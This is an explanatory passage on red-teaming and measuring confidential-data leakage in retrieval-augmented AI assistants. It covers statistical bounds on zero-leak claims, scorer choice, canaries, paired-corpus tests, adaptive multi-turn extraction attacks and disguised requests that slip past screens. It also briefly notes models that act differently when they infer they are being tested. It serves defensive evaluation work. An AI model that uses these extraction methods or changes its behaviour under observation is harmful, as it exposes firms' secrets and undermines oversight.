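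An earlier paper by many of the same researchers, *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), proposes a method that needs no training. It uses a small set of labelled examples to calculate an anchor for each permission class, which is the average of that class's activations. When a question arrives, the system measures how far the question's activations are from the anchor for the requester's class. If they are close, it leaves them unchanged, and if they are far away, it refuses to answer. If they are in between, it moves them towards that anchor and away from the anchors for forbidden classes.

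The test used 11,000 invented questions covering five company departments. The violation rate is based on how often restricted terms appear in the answers, so it may miss paraphrases. The attack rate is the share of adversarial prompts that got past the permission limits.

| Model | Measure | No permission rule | Rule in the prompt | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Violations | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
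| Llama3-8B | Successful attacks | 90.3% | 27.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Violations | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Successful attacks | 91.7% | 27.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-7B | Violations | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Successful attacks | 89.4% | 31.0% | 8.4% |

The headline figure of up to 86.5% fewer violations comes from Gemma and compares anchors with no permission rule. Compared with a rule in the prompt, which takes a firm almost no effort to write, anchors only halved Qwen's violations. They also made answers 10% to 25% slower than with no rule. On Gemma, the share of answers that met the authorised request fell from 81.2% with a prompt rule to 75.2% with anchors, though it rose slightly on Llama.

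It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from steering. In one test, removing the pull towards the permitted anchor left violations at 1.3%, the same as at the recommended strength. Refusing the most distant questions may account for much of the improvement.

A large relative reduction in successful attacks can still leave a high absolute rate. Zhang and colleagues report cutting successful attacks by up to 90.7%, but 9.3% of attacks on the Llama model still worked. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 62% chance of at least one success.

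## What a claim of zero leakage says, and what evidence can support it

Several results so far are zeros. Permit leaked 0.0% of the time in its main test on Llama, FIDES with its checks let no injection through, and row-level security returned no other tenant's data in 1,000 queries. A vendor could advertise any of these as "zero leakage", but the phrase can stand for three different claims:

- **Observed zero:** nobody found a leak in a particular test.
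- **Bounded rate:** the assistant leaks in less than a stated share of cases.
- **Conditional guarantee:** the assistant cannot leak as long as certain assumptions are true.

### The evidence each claim needs

To support a claim that a test found no leaks, a vendor needs only an honest record of the test, including the number of trials and what the testers counted as a leak. The claim covers only that test, so the vendor isn't promising that the model won't leak when asked future questions.

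A claim that the leak rate is below some limit also covers future questions, so it needs more evidence than a claim about the test results alone. The trials must resemble the questions the assistant will face, there must be enough of them, and the scorer (the person or program that judges the answers) must be able to recognise a leak.

A conditional guarantee of zero leakage needs an argument from the system's design, such as the noninterference argument for a gate at retrieval, and evidence that the argument's assumptions hold. As with refusal, trials without leaks cannot establish the guarantee on their own.

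Thornton and colleagues tested a clinic's gate on every possible request, and it matched the clinic's handwritten policy each time, so the result has no sampling error. But the guarantee it supports holds only if the labels are correct.

According to Liu and colleagues, claims of zero residual leakage in RAG research almost always depend on fragile assumptions, such as flawless permission data or attackers who name their target in the question. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) makes a similar point about defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training. A defence's mathematical certificate gives no protection against attacks that don't meet its condition.

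Checking an assumption by sampling can reintroduce sampling error. Suppose a firm has a million files, and an auditor checks 1,000 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes. By the calculation explained below, up to 0.3% of the labels could still be wrong. The gate might therefore expose as many as 3,000 files even if it works perfectly.

### What the testers counted

A zero also depends on which event is counted. Liu and colleagues sorted their 118 studies by measured endpoint, the event that a study's main measure records.

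| Event that the study measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| An answer reproduces protected wording | 8 |
| An answer reveals a personal identifier, such as a phone number | 6 |
| Someone reconstructs source text from stored vectors or another channel | 7 |
| A mathematical privacy bound, or a shift in the model's probabilities | 6 |
| The system retrieves a closed document or answers from it | 26 |
| Someone detects that a system holds or has used particular documents | 18 |
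| An attack corrupts an answer, or the answer credits the wrong source | 47 |

An assistant can score zero in one row and still fail in another. For example, it might never quote the closure plan but refuse questions in a way that shows the plan is in the store. Inferring a document's presence this way is called membership inference, and a test for quotation would miss it. The name of a measure is not much help in identifying which failure was tested. A low "attack success rate", the most common type of measure in the survey, can mean that an attacker failed to extract personal data or merely failed to make the assistant obey a planted instruction.

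*LeakDojo* (2026), a study of attacks on RAG systems, measures two such events separately. It counts the different passages that the attack queries retrieve, and it counts the queries whose answers repeat more than half of a retrieved passage, based on words that appear in the same order. That threshold suits an attacker who wants to copy the whole store. It would not work for the Leeds closure, because an answer that gave away the date in ten words could match at most 5% of a 200-word passage. The measured leak rate could therefore be zero even if every answer revealed the closure.

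The copying filter that Liu and colleagues tested had a similar limitation. Its 0.0% copying rate reflected a conditional guarantee that no single answer would contain a long quotation. The guarantee held even while an attacker recovered many of the hidden facts.

It also did not cover copying spread across several answers. When an attacker collected a passage in pieces over four turns, copying reappeared in one of the 39 cases where the attack had worked on Qwen3-8B without the filter, and in four of the 52 such cases for Phi-4-14B. A version of the filter that checked the whole session stopped these too.

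### How high a leak rate can be after a clean test

Suppose an assistant leaks with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that the test finds no leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound at 95% confidence, find the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes it from a 1983 paper in a medical journal and applies it to red-team tests, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail.

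The last column below assumes 10,000 queries a day, all of the kind that was tested.

| Trials without a leak | Upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 582 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.3 |

The bound does not estimate the true leak rate, which may be zero. But an assistant that leaks in 0.1% of cases has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a leak. If a firm ran this test on three such assistants, it should expect about one to show no leaks.

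For row-level security, the bound of 0.3% is still above the 0.2% measured for the system it was supposed to improve on.

Kaur uses the same arithmetic to defend red-team tests against critics who consider them nearly worthless. If a failure occurs in 1% of cases, 299 trials are enough to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, and many public test sets are larger than that. If it occurs in 0.01% of cases, the tester needs about 30,000 trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies agents that work in several steps, proves a minimum for the average number of clean trials that any valid evaluation needs, however the tester divides them up.

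Some published intervals understate the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues report an interval of 0.0% to 0.0% for the filter's result of zero because they calculated it by resampling their observations, and resampling a list of zeros gives only zeros. This interval isn't misleading where the filter makes long quotations impossible. But if an ordinary red-team test found no leaks on the same 40 items, the exact upper bound would be 7.2%.

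### Missed leaks, rewordings and repeated attempts

A scorer that misses some leaks makes a clean result more likely. If it catches a share s of them, the test puts a bound on s × p instead of on the leak rate p, so the tester must divide the bound by s. With a scorer that catches 70% of leaks, the bound after 1,000 clean trials rises from 0.30% to 0.43%.

That assumption may be generous. One of Liu and colleagues' automatic measures, which searched for the exact answers to questions about a document, found any in only 51.8% of the responses from which human judges thought a reader could recover some of the source. With that scorer, the bound would be 0.58%.

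Dividing by s works only if the leaks in the test resemble those used to measure the scorer. A program that searches for "February" will miss every answer that reveals the closure only through advice about a trainee's contract. For such leaks s is zero, so a clean result places no limit on their rate, however many trials there were.

Rewordings of the same question are not independent trials. Suppose the 1,000 trials consist of 20 rewordings of a question about each of 50 documents. If each document leaks under every wording or under none, the test has only 50 independent results and the bound is 5.8%.

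Real correlations usually lie in between. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 345 independent trials, and the bound is 0.87%. Kaur calls this a rough approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

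Changing what counts as one trial can make a result look better without any new data. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, a test for false alarms found none among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under each test condition gives zero out of 54 and lowers the limit to 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and uses the finer count only as a description.

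Kaur found a related ambiguity in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with a harmful response. That gives a rate per prompt, but not the chance that any single response a user receives is harmful.

Even an accurate bound per attempt may be too weak for a secret that the firm can lose only once. The chance of at least one leak in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a leak rate of 0.3% per attempt, 500 attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one leak. To keep that chance below 5%, the firm would need a rate of about 0.01% per attempt, and supporting that figure would take about 29,000 trials without a leak.

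### The same model under different scorers and budgets

Experiments on jailbreaks show how much these choices can matter. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026) gave three small open models 50 harmful requests and judged the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. A trained classifier gave each response a risk score. Finally, the model Qwen3-30B judged each response against written criteria about whether it was specific and convincing.

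When the researchers gave Llama 2-7B each request once, without any jailbreak, all three scorers recorded zero successes. They then generated 100 responses to each request with the same wording and settings, and counted a request as successful if the scorer accepted any response or the best one.

| Scorer | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
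| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 0% | 50% |

An informal reading by hand put the last figure at about 42%. The clean result on 50 requests had therefore missed failures on roughly half of them. This is consistent with the bound, because zero failures in 50 responses allows a failure rate of up to 5.8% per response, and even a rate of 0.7% would give about a 50% chance of at least one failure in 100 responses.

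The difference between 50% and 100% comes from the scorer. The gap was even wider for attacks that translated requests into less widely spoken languages. Keyword matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while Qwen3-30B counted four (2.7%). Many of the responses that keyword matching counted as successes did not answer the request. The researchers inspected 50 responses from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

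False alarms also accumulate when a scorer checks many responses to the same request. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will flag 39.5% of requests after 50 responses each. A firm that tests for leaks therefore needs to measure both false alarms and missed leaks, although missed leaks are the greater danger when it wants to claim zero leakage.

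These percentages cannot predict how often an office assistant would leak, because the models were small, the requests concerned harmful content rather than confidential files, and nobody had independently checked the accuracy of the Qwen3 scorer. The researchers did not repeat the whole experiment and do not claim statistical significance. But the jump from zero is too large to ignore, and the person asking needed no skill to cause it.

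### What more trials cannot settle

Kaur lists three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from a red-team test. There must be enough trials, they must represent real use, and success on them must carry over to attacks outside the test. Running more trials of the same kind helps only with the first condition.

Suppose all 1,000 questions in the Leeds test ask directly for the closure date, and the assistant refuses every time. The 0.3% bound then applies only to direct requests. When the team leader asks what to plan for next year, the assistant might leak the closure in every answer without affecting the test result. To measure such leaks, the firm would need different questions, drawn from what its employees ask.

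Kaur measured this kind of mismatch by comparing two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The harmful prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is only weak evidence of how well the prompts represent real attacks, because most of the users were not attacking anything and no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

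The hardest step is generalizing from the tested attacks to an attacker who adapts. The bound applies to the average leak rate over the tester's questions, but an attacker looks for the exceptions. Suppose one wording in 10,000 always makes the assistant leak. A test of 1,000 random wordings would miss it about 90% of the time, and anyone who found it could use it every time.

In tests of the copying filter, human judges read 18 filtered responses from Qwen3-8B to two fixed prompts and found substantial recovery of the source in none, which puts an upper bound of 15% on the rate of substantial recovery. The adaptive attacker recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. The two measures differ, but a larger sample of responses to the fixed prompts would not have shown what happens on the third turn. Only 11 of the 118 studies in Liu and colleagues'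 survey allowed an attacker to send several queries and adapt them to the replies, while 51 allowed a single query.

A firm can include adaptive attackers in its test, but it must then count campaigns instead of messages. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has completed one trial. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method by counting those messages as 100 trials. Ten independent campaigns without a leak give an upper bound of 26% on the chance that the next campaign succeeds.

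That looks worse than 0.3%, but one campaign can provide far more evidence than one fixed prompt. If an attack method succeeds against 90% of unsafe assistants and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure reduces the odds that an assistant is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that about 4,400 fixed prompts would be needed for the same evidence if the unsafe assistant leaked on 0.1% of them and the acceptable one on 0.05%. But if the attack succeeded against 85% of acceptable assistants, its failure would reduce the odds only by a factor of 1.5. These success rates are illustrative, not measured.

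To estimate the 90%, the tester needs a positive control, a system known to leak. In Leeds this could be the same assistant with its protection turned off. Without a control, a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak. Liu and colleagues describe a study that tried to reconstruct clinical notes from their vectors. Even without the defence, the reconstructions scored only 0.009 on a 0-to-1 scale of overlap with the original text, so a low score with the defence was no evidence that the defence worked.

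A positive control shows that today's attackers are competent. Future attackers may use methods that none of them tried, and a sample of current attack campaigns cannot establish an upper limit on how often those methods will succeed. New wording cannot change what a deterministic gate lets through, but a firm that relies on such a gate must still check for errors in the labels, bugs in the code, and any route by which text can reach the model without passing the gate.

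## Designing the red-team test

The Leeds firm should write its test plan before anyone sees an answer, so that nobody can redefine a leak to suit the result. The test documents will contain invented facts, which staff might act on if they found them in the live store, so the tester works on a copy of the system with the same model, settings and index.

### Policy, requesters and outlets

The test plan starts from the firm's written policy rather than its permission settings, which may be wrong. For each document, whoever has authority over it writes down what each requester may learn. The policy must also specify whether the closure plan's existence is secret.

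The Leeds test needs at least five requesters: a director, a project team member, the team leader, a new recruit, and the finance manager, who has confidential clearance but isn't on the project team. With four documents, that makes 20 decisions to check. The director and the project team member may read the plan, so refusing to share it with either of them counts as over-blocking.

The tester then lists every outlet through which text or a hint could reach someone.

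| Outlet | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Answers | The closure, its date, or advice that makes sense only if the office closes |
| Citations | The title or folder of a closed document |
| Refusals | A refusal that appears only when there is something to hide |
| Tool calls | Closed text in a search query, an email or a calendar entry |
| Logs and histories | Closed text where support staff or later users can read it |
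| Text retrieved but not shown | Closed passages in the context of someone who may not read them |

To test whether refusals leak information, the tester asks the same question about a real confidential plan, such as closing the Leeds office, and an invented one, such as closing the York office, and compares the replies. If the model refuses only the Leeds question, the refusal suggests that the plan exists. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, a DeepSeek model never mentioned a secret or gave a reason for refusing, but it refused when the request contained a fragment of the secret, and that pattern was enough to identify the fragment.

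Leaks through stored text are easy to overlook. Bodea and colleagues warn that later queries can retrieve sensitive answers from logs, conversation histories and caches. *CanaryBench* (2026) tests for leaks in automatic summaries of groups of conversations, which a firm might circulate to show what staff are asking about.

### Canaries

A canary is an invented fact or string that the tester plants in a restricted document. If it appears elsewhere, that proves a leak. The Leeds test needs both kinds of canary.

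An exact string might be a random project code, with one code in the closure plan and a different one in the board minutes. Software can search every outlet for these codes, and a match identifies the source document. False alarms are almost impossible if the codes are long enough.

The scoring rule still matters. *CanaryBench* counts a leak only if the whole string appears verbatim. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (2026), a study of malicious documents in RAG systems, also counts partial matches. It uses strings in several formats, including imitation access keys and database addresses, to check that its results don't depend on one kind of string.

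An attacker may also know about the canaries. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) uses canaries to detect extraction at runtime and tests them against attackers who make the model omit the canary string, disguise its output or reword the stolen text. A search for the original string could miss all three attacks.

A fact canary can reveal a leak even when the model rewords the document. Suppose the test copy of the plan says that the Leeds staff will move to Selby, a town that no other document mentions. If the model advises the team leader to check the trains to Selby, it has leaked the plan without quoting it.

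The canary must be relevant enough for the assistant to use but hard to guess. A bizarre fact is easy to recognise, but it is unlikely to come up in advice about next year. Selby is more useful, though the model might suggest it by chance. To measure how often that happens, the tester asks the same questions with no canary in the store and counts how often Selby appears.

The tester must also decide whether an output that gives a wrong value for the secret counts as a leak. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), one detector flagged 11,400 outputs, of which 6,426 contained the real secret and 4,974 contained a wrong value. A wrong closing date still reveals the closure, whereas a wrong access code reveals nothing about the right one.

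Both kinds of canary miss advice that mentions neither the string nor the fact, such as the advice about the trainee's contract.

### The paired-corpus test

The paired-corpus test can detect such hints because it doesn't require a list of forbidden facts. It tests for noninterference directly, by changing the restricted document and checking whether the answers change.

1. Make two stores that differ only in the closure plan. In store A, the office closes in February. In store B, it doubles in size. Both versions have the same title, length, label and access list.
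2. Write 1,000 questions that the team leader might ask. Assign 500 at random to each store.
3. Run each question in a new session with empty caches.
4. Give each answer to a judge who has both versions of the plan but not the name of the store. The judge guesses which store produced the answer.

If the plan has no effect on the answers, the judge should be right about 500 times out of 1,000. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 15.8, so a score of 530 is 1.9 standard deviations above chance. A result at least that far from 500, in either direction, has a probability of about 6%, so 530 is compatible with chance by the usual 5% standard. A score of 560 is 3.8 standard deviations above chance, with a probability of about 0.02%, so the plan almost certainly affected the answers.

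The tester has to choose the two-sided test in advance, because the one-sided probability of scoring 530 or more is only 3%. A two-sided test is appropriate because a score far below 500 is also evidence of a leak. The models that Holtzman and West tested sometimes avoided a secret subject so consistently that the guesser was wrong more often than right.

A score near 500 may mean only that the questions were too easy. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on examples supplied in a model's prompt, planting a canary in half the trials. Against a defence in which GPT-5 checked each output and blocked any leak it found, a standard prompt injection left the auditor's accuracy near 50%. But with questions designed to make the reply depend on the canary, the auditor fully detected it on every model tested. Detecting a canary is easier than extracting an unknown document,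 so this result describes a worst case.

### What a null result leaves open

Even with good questions, 1,000 trials can miss a substantial effect. If the plan visibly affects a share f of the answers and the judge guesses at random on the rest, the judge's expected accuracy is 0.5 + f/2. If the judge is right 530 times, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 50% to 56%, so the plan could be affecting as many as 12% of answers. The tester would need about 78,000 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on 1% of answers.

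Canaries are much better for detecting rare, obvious leaks. If none of 1,000 independent answers contains a canary, the rate of such leaks is probably no more than 0.3%. The paired test is better for detecting a faint influence on many answers. It becomes more sensitive to rare leaks if the judge also marks the guesses it is sure of. If it marked ten guesses and all ten were correct, that would be strong evidence of a leak, even if the total score was close to 500.

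The judge may also be too weak. Fairoze and colleagues trained programs that recovered numbers from replies in which an ordinary reader would see nothing. The firm can train a similar program on the answers to half the questions and test it on the rest. Fairoze and colleagues add that because such tests use only the model's text, the results are a lower limit on what someone with access to the model's internal calculations could extract.

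Testing whether the assistant gives away the existence of a plan requires a third store with no plan, because both of these stores contain one. If the judge sees only the answers, the test doesn't cover leaks through citations or response times.

A simpler comparison asks whether answers from different stores differ more than repeated answers from the same store. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, asked each question twice at each size of a growing collection of web pages. If w is the average agreement within one version of the store and c is the average agreement between versions, the excess change is:

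D = w − c

Answers from the smallest and largest versions of the store disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, but repeated answers from the same version disagreed 10.9% of the time. The change in the store therefore accounted for only about 10 percentage points, and a tester who attributed every difference to it would have estimated twice the actual effect. Ning and Li studied updates to a public collection, not secrets. In Leeds, the same calculation could show that the answers no longer mentioned the budget deadlines, which a judge looking for hints of a closure might ignore.

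### Askers and their budgets

Results depend on who asks the questions and how hard they try, so the plan needs separate trials for each kind of asker.

**Ordinary users** ask about budgets, rooms and recruitment without trying to find out about the closure. The tester should take these questions from real use where possible. Each unrelated question counts as one trial.

**A persistent insider** has heard a rumour and asks about it from different angles, perhaps in 50 messages over a week. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) measures leakage over the whole conversation, as the reduction in uncertainty about the secret. The Leeds tester can use a simpler version, in which a judge reads the complete transcript and guesses the month the office closes. If the tester chose the month at random, a judge with no information will be right one time in 12.

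The red-team test needs an adaptive attacker, one that studies each reply before writing the next message. Fixed questions are no substitute, since GPT-5-Mini scored 99% on a fixed password test but paid workers defeated it on more than a third of its tasks. The test plan should state how many messages and hours the attacker gets, which tools are available, and what the attacker knows about the defence. Each complete attack campaign counts as one trial.

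**An injected document** might be a supplier's brochure with hidden instructions. The tester checks the model's actions, such as sending emails, as well as its answers. The document has no effect unless the search returns it, so *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* tests its attack both by placing the text directly in the context and by letting a search find it. The study uses 200 samples per main condition and records failed model calls separately, because a call that produced no answer is not a successful defence.

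### Changes that can break a working system

A system may pass all these trials and still fail when someone's access rights change. The tester should repeat the relevant questions immediately after each change and again later, and record how long the old access lasts.

| Change | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked access | Removes the finance manager from the project team after she has asked about the closure | She can still get the date, in the old conversation or a new one |
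| Moved file | Moves the plan from an open folder to the executives' folder | The team leader's search still returns the indexed copy |
| Warm cache | Has a director ask about next year, then has the team leader ask the same question | The team leader receives any part of the director's answer |
| New group | Creates a group for Leeds managers and gives it access to internal documents | A manager gains access to the plan, or cannot read the staffing policy |

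### Which parts of a RAG system drive leakage

The firm also needs to know which changes deserve the most attention. *LeakDojo*, which researchers at Tsinghua University and Ant International released in May 2026, lets a tester change one component of a RAG system at a time. The researchers used it to run six published attacks on 14 models and four document collections, including emails from the energy company Enron.

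Each attack normally had 200 queries, and the search returned up to five passages for each. The most an attack could extract was therefore 1,000 different passages. Coverage is the share of that maximum that the attack retrieved. The trigger rate is the share of queries that made the model copy a retrieved passage, and cumulative leakage is the share of the maximum that appeared in the answers. The researchers found that:

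cumulative leakage ≈ coverage × trigger rate

In one attack on the Enron emails, coverage was 81.2% and the trigger rate was 58.5%. Their product is 47.5%, close to the measured leakage of 46.2%.

The amount leaked depended heavily on the model. One attack extracted 88.3% of the maximum from the emails when Gemini-3-flash wrote the answers, but only 6.8% when DeepSeek-V3 did. Another attack extracted 64.4% from DeepSeek-V3, so its low score on the first doesn't show that it is safe. Models that scored higher on a general test of following instructions also tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.58).

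Other components had smaller or mixed effects. A rewriter, which turns a user's question into several better search queries, increased coverage and made even poor attack queries effective. A reranker, which reorders the search results, changed little. A summariser, which condenses passages before the model receives them, reduced leakage but made the answers less faithful to their sources.

A firm that tests its screen only with published attacks can miss requests disguised as ordinary tasks. In one study, a model that screened incoming questions cut one attack's leakage on financial documents from 57.5% to 0.2%. When the researchers disguised the request as an ordinary task, leakage rose to 59.6% with the screen still on. Adding a filter for copied output reduced it to 26.5%.

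The query budget also affected how much an attack extracted. In a longer run, one attack reached 30.4% coverage after 500 queries and 83.7% after 6,000, though the last 1,000 added only 1.5 percentage points. LeakDojo treats 200 queries as enough to compare attacks, which is reasonable, but a firm that wants to know how much a patient attacker could extract needs results for several budgets.

The researchers found that leakage ranged from 39.4% to 56.5% across five settings for the randomness of the model's answers, although they describe the effect as small. The Leeds tester should therefore use the settings the firm will use in practice.

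LeakDojo has no access tiers. It counts any copied passage as a leak, even if a real user would be entitled to read it, and it doesn't count hints. Its percentages therefore can't predict how often the Leeds assistant would reveal the closure. But its formula helps to explain how the two forms of protection differ. A correctly working gate before the search reduces coverage of closed passages to zero for any model. With refusal, the search can still retrieve those passages, and the refusal is meant to lower the trigger rate.

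### Positive controls and human readers

Before anyone accepts a result of zero, the tester must run a positive control, a deliberately leaky version of the assistant that the test should catch. One control gives the team leader's assistant the whole closure plan and no rule against disclosing it. If the judge in the paired test still scores about 500, the test can't detect even an unprotected secret.

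The firm also needs subtler controls, because an assistant that announces the closure is easy to catch. The tester can write 50 answers that only hint at the closure, mix them with harmless ones and count how many the scorer finds. Finding 45 would suggest a detection rate of 90%, though with 50 examples the true rate could be about 80%. In another control, the tester puts the wrong label on the plan and checks that the test detects when the gate releases it.

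Kaur warns that a positive control can mislead if a model behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested. Random codes might reveal the test to a refusal-based assistant, so some trials should use only realistic documents and questions.

The scorer should have access to the secret. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* compares six automatic judges on 26,854 stored outputs. Three search for the known secret, and the other three have no copy of it. One of the three without a copy is a general safety model, whose "unsafe" verdict counts as a leak. Such a model would likely miss a polite sentence revealing that an office will close in February, because nothing in the sentence is unsafe.

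People who know the plan should then check a random sample of answers without knowing the scorer's verdicts. The sample must include answers the scorer passed, since reading only the flagged ones can reveal false alarms but not missed leaks. If the readers find no leaks in 300 passed answers, up to about 1% of the passed answers could still contain one. Two people should read each answer independently, because it is often debatable whether an answer hints at the plan.

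### Leakage beside usefulness

With every leak rate, the tester should report how often the assistant withheld information the same requesters were entitled to and how often it answered them correctly. If the assistant avoids many tasks, the tester should also report the leak rate among those it attempted. For the team leader, a correct answer includes the hiring rounds, the budget deadlines and the lease date.

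A combined score such as F1 can hide leaks. *PRISM* (2026), a system that detects leaks between cooperating models, has an F1 score of 0.927 and a leak rate of 0% when it can use the models' internal data. A text-only version has a higher F1 score, 0.947, but a leak rate of 1.4%, so a firm that chose on F1 would pick the version that leaks. The comparison used 200 tasks, but no whole number of leaks out of 200 gives 1.4%, so that rate must have a different denominator. A reader would need that denominator to calculate how high the true rate could be.

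### Different priorities for refusal and for gates

For a refusal-based assistant, the most important result is how often adaptive campaigns succeed within a stated budget. The paired test comes next, because the plan is in the context and may influence answers that never mention it. Over-blocking also matters a lot, because refusing more is the easiest way for such an assistant to look secure.

For a structural system, the tester should first check the gate's decisions against the written policy for every requester and every kind of label. The system fails if any closed passage enters the context for an unauthorised requester, even if the answer is harmless. Testing revoked access, moved files, caches and new groups matters more than testing cleverly worded prompts, because wording doesn't affect a deterministic gate's decisions.

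The paired test is also stronger for a structural system, because the tester can compare the model's inputs instead of its answers. If the team leader's question produces exactly the same context from store A and store B, and nothing else the model uses has changed, the plan can't have affected her answer. This comparison needs no judge, and it is practical if the search is stable. Ning and Li found theirs was, running every search twice and getting the same documents and text each time.

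A security proof depends on assumptions that a tester should check. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) proves that an encrypted document store keeps its contents confidential from someone who can see only the stored data. The proof assumes that special hardware protects the keys while the system is running. A tester should therefore look for keys or decrypted text in logs and memory, and check that one user's login can't open another user's documents.

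### When to test again

A test result applies to only one version of the system, so the firm should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the search software or the way it builds the index. A more capable model may leak more. Holtzman and West detected leakage in stories by models with 12 billion or more parameters, but not in stories by models with 3 or 8 billion.

A system's answers can change even when its accuracy stays stable. When Ning and Li enlarged the document collection, accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. But on 40 of 400 questions, the two answers from the larger collection agreed with each other and contradicted both answers from the smaller one.

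A small retest can't show that a new version is as safe as the old one. Kaur calculates that each version needs about 3,679 trials to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Detecting a rise of the same size would take about as many. With fewer trials, the firm should judge the new version against a fixed limit and repeat the adaptive campaigns from the start. It should keep every question that has caused a leak and add new ones, because developers may have fixed only the known cases.

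### What the test report should state

Companies often leave out figures that readers need. In a preliminary review of nine public safety reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the reports described how far related trials depended on one another. The table below adapts Kaur's reporting template to confidential documents.

| What the report should state | What to conclude if it is missing |
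|---|---|
| The written policy and who approved it | The tester may have checked the permission settings against themselves, so oversharing could remain |
| The versions of the model, instructions and index, with the test date | The result may describe a system that the firm no longer uses |
| The definition of a leak and the outlets watched | The result covers, at most, quotations in answers |
| The kinds of canary and where the tester planted them | Paraphrases or whole documents may have gone untested |
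| The result of the paired test, including the number of trials and the choice of a one-sided or two-sided calculation | The restricted text may influence answers without appearing in them |
| Each kind of asker, with the budget and knowledge allowed | The result covers fixed questions only, not an attacker who adapts |
| The exact numbers of leaks and trials, and what counted as one trial | Nobody can calculate an upper limit on the leak rate |
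| How many trials shared a document, question or template | The true upper limit may be higher than the stated one |
| The results of the positive controls | A zero may mean only that the test could not detect leaks |
| The human check of the scorer, including answers it passed | The true leak rate may be higher by an unknown factor |
| Over-blocking and correct answers for each requester | The assistant may leak little because it refuses too much |
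| The results after changes in access, files, caches and groups | The result applies only while nobody's rights change |
| For a gate, the label audit and the search for routes around it | Any guarantee depends on assumptions that nobody has checked |
| The changes that will trigger a new test | The result may lapse at the next update without anyone noticing |
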